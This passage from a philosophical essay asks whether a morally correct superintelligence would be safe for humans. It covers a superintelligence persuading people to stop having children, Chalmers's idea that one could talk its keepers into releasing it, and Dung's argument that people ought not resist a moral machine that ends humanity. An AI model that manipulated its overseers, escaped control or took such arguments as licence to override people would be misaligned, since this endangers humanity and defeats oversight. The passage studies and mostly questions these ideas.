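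A machine that reached this conclusion might try to persuade people. Torres imagines a superintelligence that convinces everyone to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over about 120 years. On what Torres calls "equivalence views", extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, so this outcome would not be bad if the machine used good arguments and no coercion. On "further-loss views", it would still be a tragedy, because it would mean no more people, art or science. Moral philosophers who agree that killing everyone would be terrible can therefore disagree about whether a moral machine should want humanity to continue.

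It would also be hard to tell whether people had freely accepted the machine's arguments. Chalmers thought a superintelligence could talk its keepers into releasing it, and such a machine could presumably make bad arguments convincing too. Metzinger expected people to declare war on the machine rather than accept its arguments, however good they were.

### Correct values that leave people out

*What might superintelligences value?*, a 2015 essay from Oxford University Press, argues that superintelligent machines might not favour humans even if they converged on correct values. It calls the more optimistic view, which some people hold, "illicitly anthropocentric". The essay reasons that every rational agent wants knowledge, because knowledge helps it achieve its goals. In trying to understand the universe, superintelligences might discover a God or a cosmic purpose and abandon their earlier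 goals to serve it. People tend to imagine a God who cares for them, but humans might be irrelevant to the God the machines discovered. Even machines designed to be friendly might then reluctantly set humans aside.

Humeans will ask why this discovery should change what a machine wants, since a paperclip maximiser could find out what the universe is for and go on making paperclips. Kantians will object that morality comes from the rational will, not from a purpose found in the universe, and that it forbids a machine to treat people as irrelevant. The essay does not refute this Kantian reason for thinking that a moral machine would respect people. But it shows that convergence alone would not be enough, because it matters what the machines converge on.

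The essay also casts doubt on whether designers lose little by trying to build in good values. It claims that only machines that understand from the inside what it is like to have goals and feelings can be *reliably* friendly. Such machines would be rational agents, so their values would converge, perhaps on something that leaves people out. A narrower machine's values might not change in this way, so trying to build a friendly machine could leave people worse off than not trying.

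This is a real risk, but a narrow machine with the wrong goal would also be deadly. Friendliness also probably does not require this kind of understanding, since a gardener can look after orchids for years without knowing what, if anything, it is like to be an orchid.

### Whether people could object

A defender of the Kantian argument might answer that if morality requires a superintelligence to end humanity, people have no right to object. Dung writes that a morally adequate superintelligence might cause human extinction if extinction was morally good, and that people "probably ought not to resist it". This reply has some force, because if people are right to be horrified by hedonium, hedonism is probably false and a moral machine would not produce hedonium. If hedonism is true, their horror may be only a prejudice in their own favour.

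But it can be right for one agent to do something and right for another to resist it. Thomas Hobbes thought a sovereign may justly condemn a man to death and the man may still fight his executioners. The reply also assumes there is a true morality. In Metzinger's scenario there is none, and the machine's only authority comes from human values. If people had heard its best arguments and still wanted humanity to continue, that would be evidence that it had misunderstood those values.

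Someone who replies that people could not rightly object if a moral machine replaced them has granted that it might do so. Even if the reply is correct, then, a moral superintelligence may not be safe.

People would also find it hard to know when the reply applied. Suppose, for illustration, that one superintelligence in ten is fully moral, that there is a 5% chance that morality requires the end of humanity, and that half of the other machines would claim that it does because this served their plans. A moral machine would then make the claim in 0.5% of cases and an immoral one in 45%, so only about one claim in 90 would come from a moral machine. A policy of not resisting machines that made the claim would mostly help immoral ones.

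Designers who want humans to survive even if morality requires otherwise cannot simply aim for a perfectly moral machine. They would have to make it partial to humans, or rule out certain outcomes in advance, as Gloor suggested people might. Häggström's objection to the preserve would then apply, because if an impartial theory such as hedonistic utilitarianism is true, they would be building a machine to do wrong on an enormous scale. Häggström wrote that he did not know what he would choose.
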